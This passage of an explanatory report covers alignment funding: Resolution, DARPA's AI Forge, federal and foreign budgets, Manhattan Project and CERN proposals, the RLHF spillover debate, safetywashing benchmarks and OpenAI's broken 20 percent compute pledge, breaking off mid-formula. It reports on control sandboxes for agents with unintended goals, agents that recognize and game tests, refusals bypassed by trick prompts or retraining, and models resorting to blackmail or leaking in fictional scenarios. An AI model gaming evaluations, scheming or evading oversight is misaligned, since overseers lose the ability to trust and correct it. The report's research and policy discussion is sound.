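In the interview, which Reed recorded on 29 June 2026, Irving said superintelligence would most likely arrive in two to three years, between mid-2028 and mid-2029. He said it could take 10 or 20 years and that he hoped it would. Resolution's launch post has the heading "Alignment is not on track", but the text beneath it says only that it's unclear whether alignment will be ready in time.

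Irving estimates that Resolution would reach its planned size just as superintelligence became likely. It aims to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million if its early work succeeds. That would be at least $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient expects to commit to all its AI safety work in 2026. An organization like this is much more likely to succeed if AI development slows down.

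Irving wants that to happen immediately, and thinks it should have started already. He would like governments to try everything from strengthening their own defences to an international treaty. He thinks even a pause of a few months could help, because the alignment methods that work may be two to ten times slower than those that don't, and a company in a race can't easily accept that slowdown. He doubts that anyone can stop progress completely. He is less worried about the economic damage, since businesses could spend years learning to use the models they already have.

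He told 80,000 Hours that agreement among fewer than ten people, mainly company heads and national leaders, could be enough to slow AI down. He found it harder to say whether one company should slow down alone. Doing so might make the others more willing to follow, but he said none of the chief executives wanted to hear that argument.

### If Resolution finds only obstacles

Resolution plans to look for evidence that alignment is hard as well as for solutions. Its research could therefore be useful even if it fails to produce a method that works, as in the most pessimistic of Anthropic's 2023 scenarios. Resolution chose not to join an AI company partly because it might need to warn people loudly, although it hopes for future money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who get rich when Anthropic goes public.

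To serve that purpose, it would have to produce more specific evidence than a lack of progress. Researchers might fail to solve a problem because it is impossible, or because they had only two years. A proof that a particular method can't work would be much stronger evidence, but a company could still argue that the proof's assumptions don't describe its models.

Barnes reported the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, and Irving considers it unsolved. He says the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all still depend partly on AI systems helping to supervise themselves. The companies may believe they can work around the problem, or that it won't appear in practice. Resolution could put more pressure on them by reproducing such a failure in a current frontier model, but it would need their cooperation or at least access to their systems.

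## Other governments' programmes and proposals for larger ones

Resolution will need AI companies to let it study their best models, and a government can push harder for that access than a non-profit can. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly about winning the AI race, but one section calls for breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness. The plan justifies this on practical grounds, warning that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" (quoted in Breaking Defense), which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

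Under the plan, DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, would lead a programme on these subjects with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. The Pentagon would also run hackathons with the departments of Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, so that outsiders can look for faults in AI systems. The plan gives no budget for any of this.

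### What AI Forge would pay for

In June 2026, DARPA launched AI Forge, a programme that will give university researchers access to frontier models and computing power. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, which draw on a January workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA thinks companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit.

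The word "alignment" is less prominent than in Britain's programme, but DARPA defines AI control as building systems that reliably carry out human intent, which is close to what most researchers mean by alignment. Several challenges deal with problems that worry Bowkis and colleagues or MIRI:

- Researchers would design secure sandboxes on the assumption that the AI agent inside may have goals its operators didn't intend. Checking every action first would be too slow, so people or software might approve only the riskiest ones in advance and audit the rest later.
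- They would look for tests that predict how an agent behaves in real use. Capable agents can recognize a test and game it, so examiners would disrupt the agent's surroundings and see how it reacts. They would also estimate the risk of rare catastrophes, which an average score can hide.
- They would work out how to judge AI-written science once the systems surpass human experts. DARPA includes research on AI itself, so any progress could help people check the work of automated alignment researchers.

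Military needs also lead to priorities that an alignment researcher might question. DARPA assumes that the benefits of continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after deployment, outweigh the risks. It asks researchers to secure such systems against enemies who feed them bad data. But continual learning also weakens any safety case, because the model in use next month may differ from the one people tested.

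The sums are small so far. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* says first-round projects can each receive up to $1.5 million, plus computing, for 12 months. DARPA's agenda doesn't give a total. Funding one project at the cap for each of the 15 challenges would cost $22.5 million before computing, somewhat less than Britain's £27 million.

Universities are interested in the programme. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. But each university may submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge, and lead researchers must be American citizens or permanent residents. The one-year limit suits building a monitoring tool much better than trying to prove a theorem about training. In late August 2026, GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

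By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed a revised set of nine challenges but still no awards. One of the nine is how to control AI systems that carry out research and development autonomously. This is very close to the handoff problem, and companies have already handed over much of that research and development.

DARPA says it will judge AI Forge by its new techniques, its shared tools, standards and benchmarks, and whether the partnership lasts. It also expects the research to help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. As in Britain, part of the case for funding the research is that people will use AI more if they can rely on it.

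### Genesis and the rest of the federal money

The Genesis Mission is a far larger programme that aims to use AI to speed up science. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies committed over $5 billion in July 2026 and chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) describes projects ranging from biotechnology to nuclear energy. One scientist at Yale will use AI to design synthetic genomes. NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI, is contributing through its centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

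None of these descriptions mentions alignment. A few of the 278 projects could still help with it, such as by producing a better way to check a model's scientific conclusions, but alignment isn't Genesis's purpose. Later awards follow the same pattern. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports another $159 million for projects and $96 million for early-career researchers in October. The early-career money alone is more than four times the maximum cost of 15 AI Forge projects.

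| US programme | Published sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round, plus computing | Interpretability, control, robustness and assurance |
| CAISI | $10–15 million a year | Testing models and developing standards |
| NIST's other AI research | $45 million for 2026 | Measurement, including safety tests |
| NSF's AI institutes | $100 million | Health, materials, education and other applications |
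| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | Using AI in science |

Two sources disagree on CAISI's funding. Almeida (2026), in *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, a post on a vendor's blog, reports $10 million for CAISI and $45 million for NIST's AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. On either figure, the main federal office for testing frontier models costs about as much as seven to ten AI Forge projects. NSF says its institutes fit the Action Plan, but their subjects have little to do with the plan's section on interpretability and control.

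The White House accord of September 2026 didn't obviously change this. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as their designers intend, and to try to stop the systems from hacking in unintended ways. The article describes no new research money, which the auditors will need because nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a capable model has the aims its designers intended.

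The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October won't do alignment research either. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it isn't a research laboratory and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. The administration also renamed CAISI, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

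Federal science money is also unstable. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the Genesis money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies while overall research funding falls in 2027. He also describes a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which research to fund. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported that NSF's leadership was in doubt and that a temporary spending law was blocking a White House budget office rule, apparently the same one. President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", so researchers who study how AI might escape control have particular reason to worry about appointees choosing the grants.

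### Smaller public budgets elsewhere

Outside the United States and Britain, most documented public funding is for institutes and testing. Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Transformer lists that institute among the first backers of Britain's Alignment Project, and DSIT also lists Australia's AI safety institute and the Canadian research organization CIFAR. CIFAR's $1 million for the project is clearly for alignment, but much of the C$50 million may go to other things, such as testing.

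Singapore put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and later made it the country's AI safety institute, but the original money covered trust technologies in general, including privacy protection. In 2025, the European Commission put out a contract worth about €9 million for help assessing dangerous models under the EU's AI Act. The work included tests for loss of control, which alignment researchers could use, but its purpose was to help regulators enforce the law.

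China is harder to assess. ChinaTalk found that independent safety work there has almost no money, but this finding was largely about philanthropy. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also does safety research, so the lack of donors doesn't show that China lacks such research.

### Priorities without a price

The first Singapore Consensus, from 2025, gives governments that want to spend more some guidance on what to study. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries contributed to it. It sorted safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It also aimed to identify subjects where rival companies and countries would benefit from sharing results. A test that detects scheming by a model is a good candidate, since neither the United States nor China gains if the other loses control of its AI.

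The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, found that tests before release don't reliably predict how models behave in real use, and that models have become better at telling tests from real use. Evidence about how well safeguards work in practice is also limited. According to the report, governments that act early may back measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

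Funding research is one of the better responses to this dilemma, because it produces the missing evidence and costs little if the danger turns out to be small. But the Singapore Consensus is a list of research subjects, and the safety report makes no policy recommendations by design, so a finance minister would not learn from either whether to spend £30 million or £30 billion.

### A Manhattan Project or a CERN

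Some people have proposed spending billions. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in a Politico essay in May 2023. He wanted the US government to bring the leading AI companies together to share their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. Companies would have to train and test risky models in highly secure data centres owned by the government. The government would also make the companies work together on alignment, let outside scientists study large models, and train models for its own use.

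Hammond's essay explains what the project would do in more detail than what it would have to discover. The project's name, taken from the Manhattan Project, is the main indication of its scale. The original cost about $2 billion in the dollars of the time and used about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year. The same share today would be more than $120 billion a year, over sixty times what the eleven listed safety funders expect to give in 2026.

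Others propose copying CERN, the European physics laboratory, where many countries share the cost of machines that none would build alone. The most detailed version is *Building CERN for AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published in January 2025. It proposes a new European-led institution, open to partners outside the EU, and estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, with a large share going to computing. The institution would aim to develop general-purpose AI that people can trust in important uses and to help Europe compete in AI.

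These two goals may conflict. CERN has no commercial rivals racing to build a bigger collider, whereas a laboratory that has to make Europe competitive in AI would train frontier models itself and become one more developer in the race. If it only studied other developers' models, it could spend much more of its effort on safety, but governments would find it harder to justify €30 billion to taxpayers. The pressure is towards competitiveness. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a €20 billion plan for giant AI data centres to CERN, and that plan was mainly meant to give European companies and scientists enough computing power.

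A shared laboratory makes more sense after an international agreement. Scher and colleagues envisage a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence once the halt they propose ends. With no rivals to race, such a laboratory would be under much less pressure to cut corners.

American think tanks have proposed more modest institutions. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI enough money to keep track of frontier AI, so that new capabilities surprise the government less often. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a separate national centre. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that CAISI, with a budget about a tenth of its British counterpart's, can't independently evaluate the most dangerous systems or respond to them. A second FAS proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would put a laboratory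 in the Commerce Department to advance the science of AI but also to promote American exports.

Congress could check the results of these plans, for example by finding out whether the government knew what a new model could do before the public did. That early knowledge would be valuable, but a government could have it and still have no idea how to align the model.

### Whether alignment could absorb the money

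The obvious objection to a Manhattan Project for alignment is that the physicists knew what they were building. Fission was discovered in 1938, and by 1941 British scientists had calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 could make a bomb. Most of the remaining work was industrial. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, took about 63 percent of the money; Hanford, which made plutonium, about 21 percent; and Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, about 4 percent.

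Alignment researchers have no equivalent of Oak Ridge. They don't agree on what an aligned superintelligence would be like, and they have no theory for calculating how much of anything they need. If a government gave them $120 billion next year, they would have to spend nearly all of it on computing power, much of it for experiments they can't agree how to interpret. They would also have trouble finding staff. Judging by McAleese's data, the technical field grows by about 21 percent a year, so it would take about 12 years to grow tenfold.

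Supporters of a large programme can reasonably reply that the Manhattan Project's success was less certain than it looks now. Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work, so its managers paid for several at once. In 1944, Los Alamos found that its simplest bomb design would fail with plutonium and had to reorganize around a much harder one. The money paid for parallel attempts and quick changes of course, and alignment research needs both. Even the Los Alamos share of the project's budget, scaled to today's economy, would be about $5 billion a year, well over twice what the listed funders expect to give.

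Staff may also be less of a limit than the growth rate suggests, because scientists move to fields that have funding. The Yale geneticist in Riddle's report had lost a federal grant in January, and wrote a new proposal for Genesis because his laboratory already used AI. At the average grant size, the 41 proposals that Britain shortlisted but didn't fund would have cost about £18 million, so a government could spend that much almost at once. But researchers might just relabel their existing work as alignment research. Reviewers who understand alignment are scarce, and they would have far more applications to read.

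The reply is weaker on testing. In July 1945, the physicists exploded a bomb in the New Mexico desert and knew they had succeeded. An alignment programme can't safely test a superintelligence that way, and a subtle mistake may produce results that look like success. More money helps with this only if some of it pays for better ways to judge the results.

This suggests starting with the parts of alignment that have a test. AI Forge's challenge on predictive evaluation is a good example, because researchers can forecast how often an agent will fail, put it to work under close supervision, and count the failures. Such a programme could usefully spend far more than $22.5 million, since it would need many models, many settings and a lot of computing. For the theoretical work, a government could copy Coefficient's grant to Resolution and hold back part of the money until the researchers show they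 can use it.

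## Human-feedback training, a safety method that improved products

Alignment work with a clear test is the easiest kind to fund on a large scale, but companies can also use it to improve their products. Capabilities spillover occurs when safety research also makes AI systems more capable or more profitable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human preferences. Safety researchers helped develop it, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

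### From backflips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it with a score. This works well in games that keep score, but it is hard to write a scoring rule for cleaning a table, and a bad rule will reward the wrong behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues, connected this difficulty to the fear that AI systems would pursue goals that differ from their developers'.

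They showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent, and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. If it gives clips A and B total scores of $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If the reward model gives two clips scores of 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73 percent. The agent then trained to get high scores from the reward model, while people went on comparing new clips so that the agent couldn't keep exploiting the reward model's mistakes. People judged less than 1 percent of what the agent did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

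Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. That model had learned to predict the next word of web pages, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. They hired 40 contractors and trained a new version, InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a sample of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
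2. The contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to each request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answered more requests, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to get higher scores from the reward model.

The contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. On tasks that called for using only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It wasn't noticeably less biased, and it still accepted false premises. It also got worse at some standard language tests, a decline that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reversed much of this decline by mixing some of the original word-prediction training back in.

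OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was trained with the same methods, using conversations in which people played both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022). The company credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful answers in its earlier models. It also admitted that ChatGPT was too wordy, partly because the people ranking answers preferred longer ones that looked more thorough. This is a mild version of the problem with the shop's chatbot that promised refunds.

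### Did RLHF do more harm than good?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, judge what a model does and train it on those judgments. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought this would take an impractical amount of human effort, so they weren't interested in the deeper problem of what to do when a model's work is too hard to judge. RLHF showed that the basic version was practical. More ambitious methods such as debate use the same machinery, and researchers can use RLHF to create realistic examples of models misleading the people who train them.

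Christiano thought the harm from speeding up AI was small. In his view, models that imitated good examples did nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable the models were, so progress would have been faster once people found out. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

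Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He doubted that another company would soon have done the same, since only Anthropic also had its own RLHF system, and it had hired many of the same people. Christiano answered in another comment that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or found something equally good.

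Their estimates were closer than they first seemed. In the discussion below the post, Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. He guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka thought the additional money would speed up AI perhaps three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. Five times Christiano's upper estimate is 20 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, which these figures don't include.

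They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, easy access and the public's failure to notice how good language models had become. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's badly behaved Bing chatbot, as an example of a chatbot without RLHF, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. The InstructGPT results partly support both of them. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few examples in its instructions 71 percent of the time. Adding examples therefore closed part of the gap, but RLHF still made the model clearly better.

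Another commenter argued to Christiano that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers had achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, they had sped up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently can matter a great deal, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is right, but if others would soon have developed RLHF, as he argued, his work did less good as well as less harm. The commenters tried to estimate the acceleration in weeks, but nobody estimated how much time RLHF had saved alignment researchers.

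### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

The benefits are hard to weigh when a more capable model also looks safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, 2024) examined how often this happens. The paper used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics into one capability score, which accounted for about 71 percent of the differences between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means they are opposite. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

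| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight of systems that people can't easily check | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Oversight, using very hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31.4% |
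| MACHIAVELLI | Acting ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A company could improve its scores on these by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. They recommended that researchers concentrate on problems that would remain, or get worse, as models became more capable.

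The study is weaker evidence about spillover. It shows that more capable models score higher on certain safety tests, but not that working on those tests makes models more capable. A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have a correlation near zero.

The scoring method can matter as much as the property being measured. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, because it also rewards models for getting more answers right. A measure of calibration error alone had only a 20.1 percent correlation.

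*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. The correlation with a standard knowledge test was 76 percent for R-Judge's main score, but only 16 percent for how often models recognized harmless records. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

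More recent studies mostly agree that capable models don't automatically behave well. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 10 percent between general capability and safe behaviour. It measures capability by Chatbot Arena ratings, although Ren and colleagues had examined the same ratings as an alignment benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that, across 21 models, those with higher scores on knowledge tests were more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44 percent. Both results fit Ren and colleagues' finding that tests of moral knowledge track capability much more closely than tests of behaviour do. But Wang and colleagues also give a reason for caution about small samples, because a strong trade-off they first found between two safety benchmarks using seven models disappeared when they used 18.

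*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks supposed to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. Scores on one version of BBQ, a bias test, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already criticized Google DeepMind for using a version of BBQ as a safety measure. Two years later, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result that companies published with a new model.

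### Spillover from oversight and interpretability

Like RLHF, oversight research has produced safety methods that also improve performance. In 2023, OpenAI researchers including Leike and Sutskever had people check every step of a model's mathematical solutions instead of only the final answer. They hoped this would encourage reasoning that people could follow and approve. When the resulting reward model chose among many attempted solutions, the share of problems solved also rose, from about 72 to 78 percent. Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean this kind of feedback and better mathematics scores, instead of work on specific safety problems.

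In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in mathematical proofs and used that model's judgments to train another to write better proofs. The system reached gold-medal standard on problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek wanted better mathematics, so this may not be spillover from safety research. It supports Christiano's argument that companies will develop such methods for their own reasons.

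Interpretability research has contributed too. In 2022, Anthropic researchers trying to understand language models described induction heads, parts of a model that notice a pattern earlier in the text and continue it. Later that year, a team led from Stanford tested a faster alternative to the transformer on the same skill. Existing designs failed, so the team built one that passed.

OpenAI's planned automated researcher could have a far larger effect, because OpenAI wants it to advance deep learning as well as alignment. But alignment research doesn't always make models more useful. The best methods from Anthropic's automated researchers made models somewhat worse at following instructions.

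### An illustrative model of two speeds

A simple model shows when spillover could cancel out the benefit of more alignment research. Let $W_a$ be the alignment work that remains and $W_c$ the work needed to build superintelligence. If $a$ and $c$ are the speeds of the two kinds of work, alignment research is in time when

$$\frac{W_a}{a} < \frac{W_c}{c}$$

The numbers below are invented. At current speeds, eight years of alignment work and five years of capability work remain. New funding doubles the speed of alignment research, and spillover speeds up capability work by the percentage shown.

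| Case | Alignment ready in | Superintelligence in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new funding | 8 years | 5 years | Three years late |
| New funding, no spillover | 4 years | 5 years | In time |
| New funding, 10% spillover | 4 years | 4.5 years | In time |
| New funding, 30% spillover | 4 years | 3.8 years | About two months late |

In this example, the research finishes in time if spillover is below 25 percent. But even at 30 percent, the funding might be worthwhile, because a company could much more easily agree to a two-month delay than a three-year one.

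The answer changes if alignment is much harder and needs, say, 40 years of work. Doubling the speed of research would still leave 20 years, while a 30 percent spillover would bring superintelligence forward by about 14 months. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism would see little benefit in the research and a serious loss of time to negotiate a treaty.

In general, a project improves the odds in this model if it speeds up alignment by a larger percentage than it speeds up capabilities. If superintelligence is five years away, bringing it forward by four weeks, Christiano's upper estimate, would speed up capabilities by about 1.6 percent, and bringing it forward by 20 weeks would speed them up by about 8 percent. RLHF quite plausibly sped up alignment research by more than 1.6 percent, since so many later methods build on it, but it is harder to judge whether the speedup exceeded 8 percent.

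The model leaves out the possibility that some capability gains would also speed up alignment. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, and plans for automated research rely on capable AI to do that work. The model also assumes that finishing alignment first is enough.

### Aligned with the wrong people

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that finishing first may not be enough. A misaligned superintelligence might take control from everyone. An AI system that ignored instructions would be of little use to an aspiring dictator, but a superintelligence that faithfully obeyed a small group could help that group take control.

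They don't think reducing one danger has to increase the other. Developers could try to align a system with everyone's interests, or limit it to narrow goals that it can complete. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to take over but too disobedient to carry out a dictator's plans. The worst combination is also possible, in which a system is still likely to take over but obedient enough for someone to cause a catastrophe with it first.

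They think many current alignment methods probably do make misuse easier in practice. RLHF makes models more helpful, including to a user who wants to make a weapon. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around this, and a small amount of further training can undo it. A malicious developer could use RLHF to reward harmful behaviour directly. Adjusting a model's internal representations requires deeper access, which outsiders would get if the company released the model openly or if they stole it.

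This argument is most convincing for methods that make a system obey whoever controls it. It applies much less to research on detecting scheming, which doesn't by itself make a model more helpful to criminals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still consider misalignment a catastrophic risk, so they don't recommend giving up on alignment. They want more work on resisting trick prompts, controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, and especially good governance.

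### Ways to limit spillover

The most direct remedy is to choose projects that do little for capabilities. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, which would help funders notice when a measure of success mainly rewards bigger models. Funders would still have to estimate whether the research itself would help developers. Detecting scheming and resisting trick prompts look like better candidates than improving answers to hard science questions.

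Avoiding all useful work would also have drawbacks. Christiano worries that it would leave alignment researchers without the engineering experience to put their ideas into practice. Companies are also more likely to adopt a safety method if it improves their products. InstructGPT spread the basic idea of RLHF far more effectively than a method that made models safer but less useful would have. A funder who accepts only projects with no spillover may therefore fund methods that nobody uses unless a regulator requires them.

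Safety researchers could instead leave commercially useful methods to the companies and work on the problems those methods won't solve. This rule makes sense when a company would develop the method soon anyway. It would have been harder to apply in 2017, when most researchers doubted that training on human judgments was practical.

Researchers could also withhold results that would help developers more than safety. This gains the most time when nobody else is close to the same discovery. But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, and a company that keeps a method to itself can still use it to build more capable models. Plan A would have companies publish their methods, while MIRI's treaty would let governments restrict some of the research. Without either arrangement, researchers could publish evidence that a problem exists but share the details of a powerful training method only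 with people who need to check it.

Funding work outside the AI companies would change which projects get done. Britain's Alignment Project and Resolution can pay for a proof that a popular method won't work, which a company has little commercial reason to want. But outside funding does little to stop spillover once the work is done, because companies can read whatever outside researchers publish. Outside researchers also have an incentive to exaggerate, since, as Ren and colleagues point out, they can win grants by describing capability research as safety work. Funders could reduce such exaggeration by asking applicants how a developer might use their results to build a more capable model, and having someone without a stake in the project check the answer.

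## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and the charge of giving cover

Visible safety research can help a developer without improving any of its models, by making continued racing look responsible. This effect is called legitimization. The charge that safety research gives cover for racing is most damaging when a company takes credit for research it then doesn't fund. The best-documented example is OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment.

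### What OpenAI promised

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI said that "over the next four years" it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence. It called the Superalignment team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised alignment a fifth of the computing power it had at the time, an amount that would not rise as the company acquired more. Its computing power then grew about threefold a year until 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been under 7 percent of the total by July 2024 and about 2 percent by July 2025. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving alignment a small and shrinking share of its computing power.

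The schedule for providing the computing power was also vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team, and all of them said it never received anything close to the promised amount. It had to rely on the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more chips between resets. The team still published some research, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

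The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning, in which case the dispute over his firing can't explain the broken promise.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved those who remained to other groups.

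OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and said safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about future ones. That is a defensible research strategy, but they didn't say how much computing power the team had received. The case against OpenAI therefore relies on anonymous sources, though they agreed on the main point and the company gave no figures to contradict them.

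### What companies disclose now

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the first results. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI systems, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it had classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

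These are shares of research computing, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes them as shares of the company's computing resources, which makes the safety effort sound larger than it is.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If three-quarters of that went to research and the July week was typical, safety research used about $400 million of computing in those six months. By comparison, the eleven funders in *AI safety funder bulletin* expect to give about $1.8 billion in the full year. The $400 million estimate is probably high, because some of the computing outside paid services goes to free users and internal tasks, but it suggests that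 company spending is too large to leave out of the field's budget.

The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing gave no figure for spending on safety research. The prospectus warned that this research competes with model development for chips, money and skilled staff.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published comparable shares, and outsiders have to guess at staffing. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the titles of companies' publications into safety, capabilities and other work. Publications are a poor guide to effort because companies have good commercial reasons to publish safety research and keep capabilities research secret.

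### What share would be enough

Gan's model offers one way to judge these shares. It starts with a company that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Over 18 months, the company goes from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The monthly danger of losing control of the AI is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

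Here $F$ is capability and $\dot{F}$ is how fast it rises. The first term is the danger of spending time at a given level, and the second is the danger of moving up. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both. It accumulates at the rate
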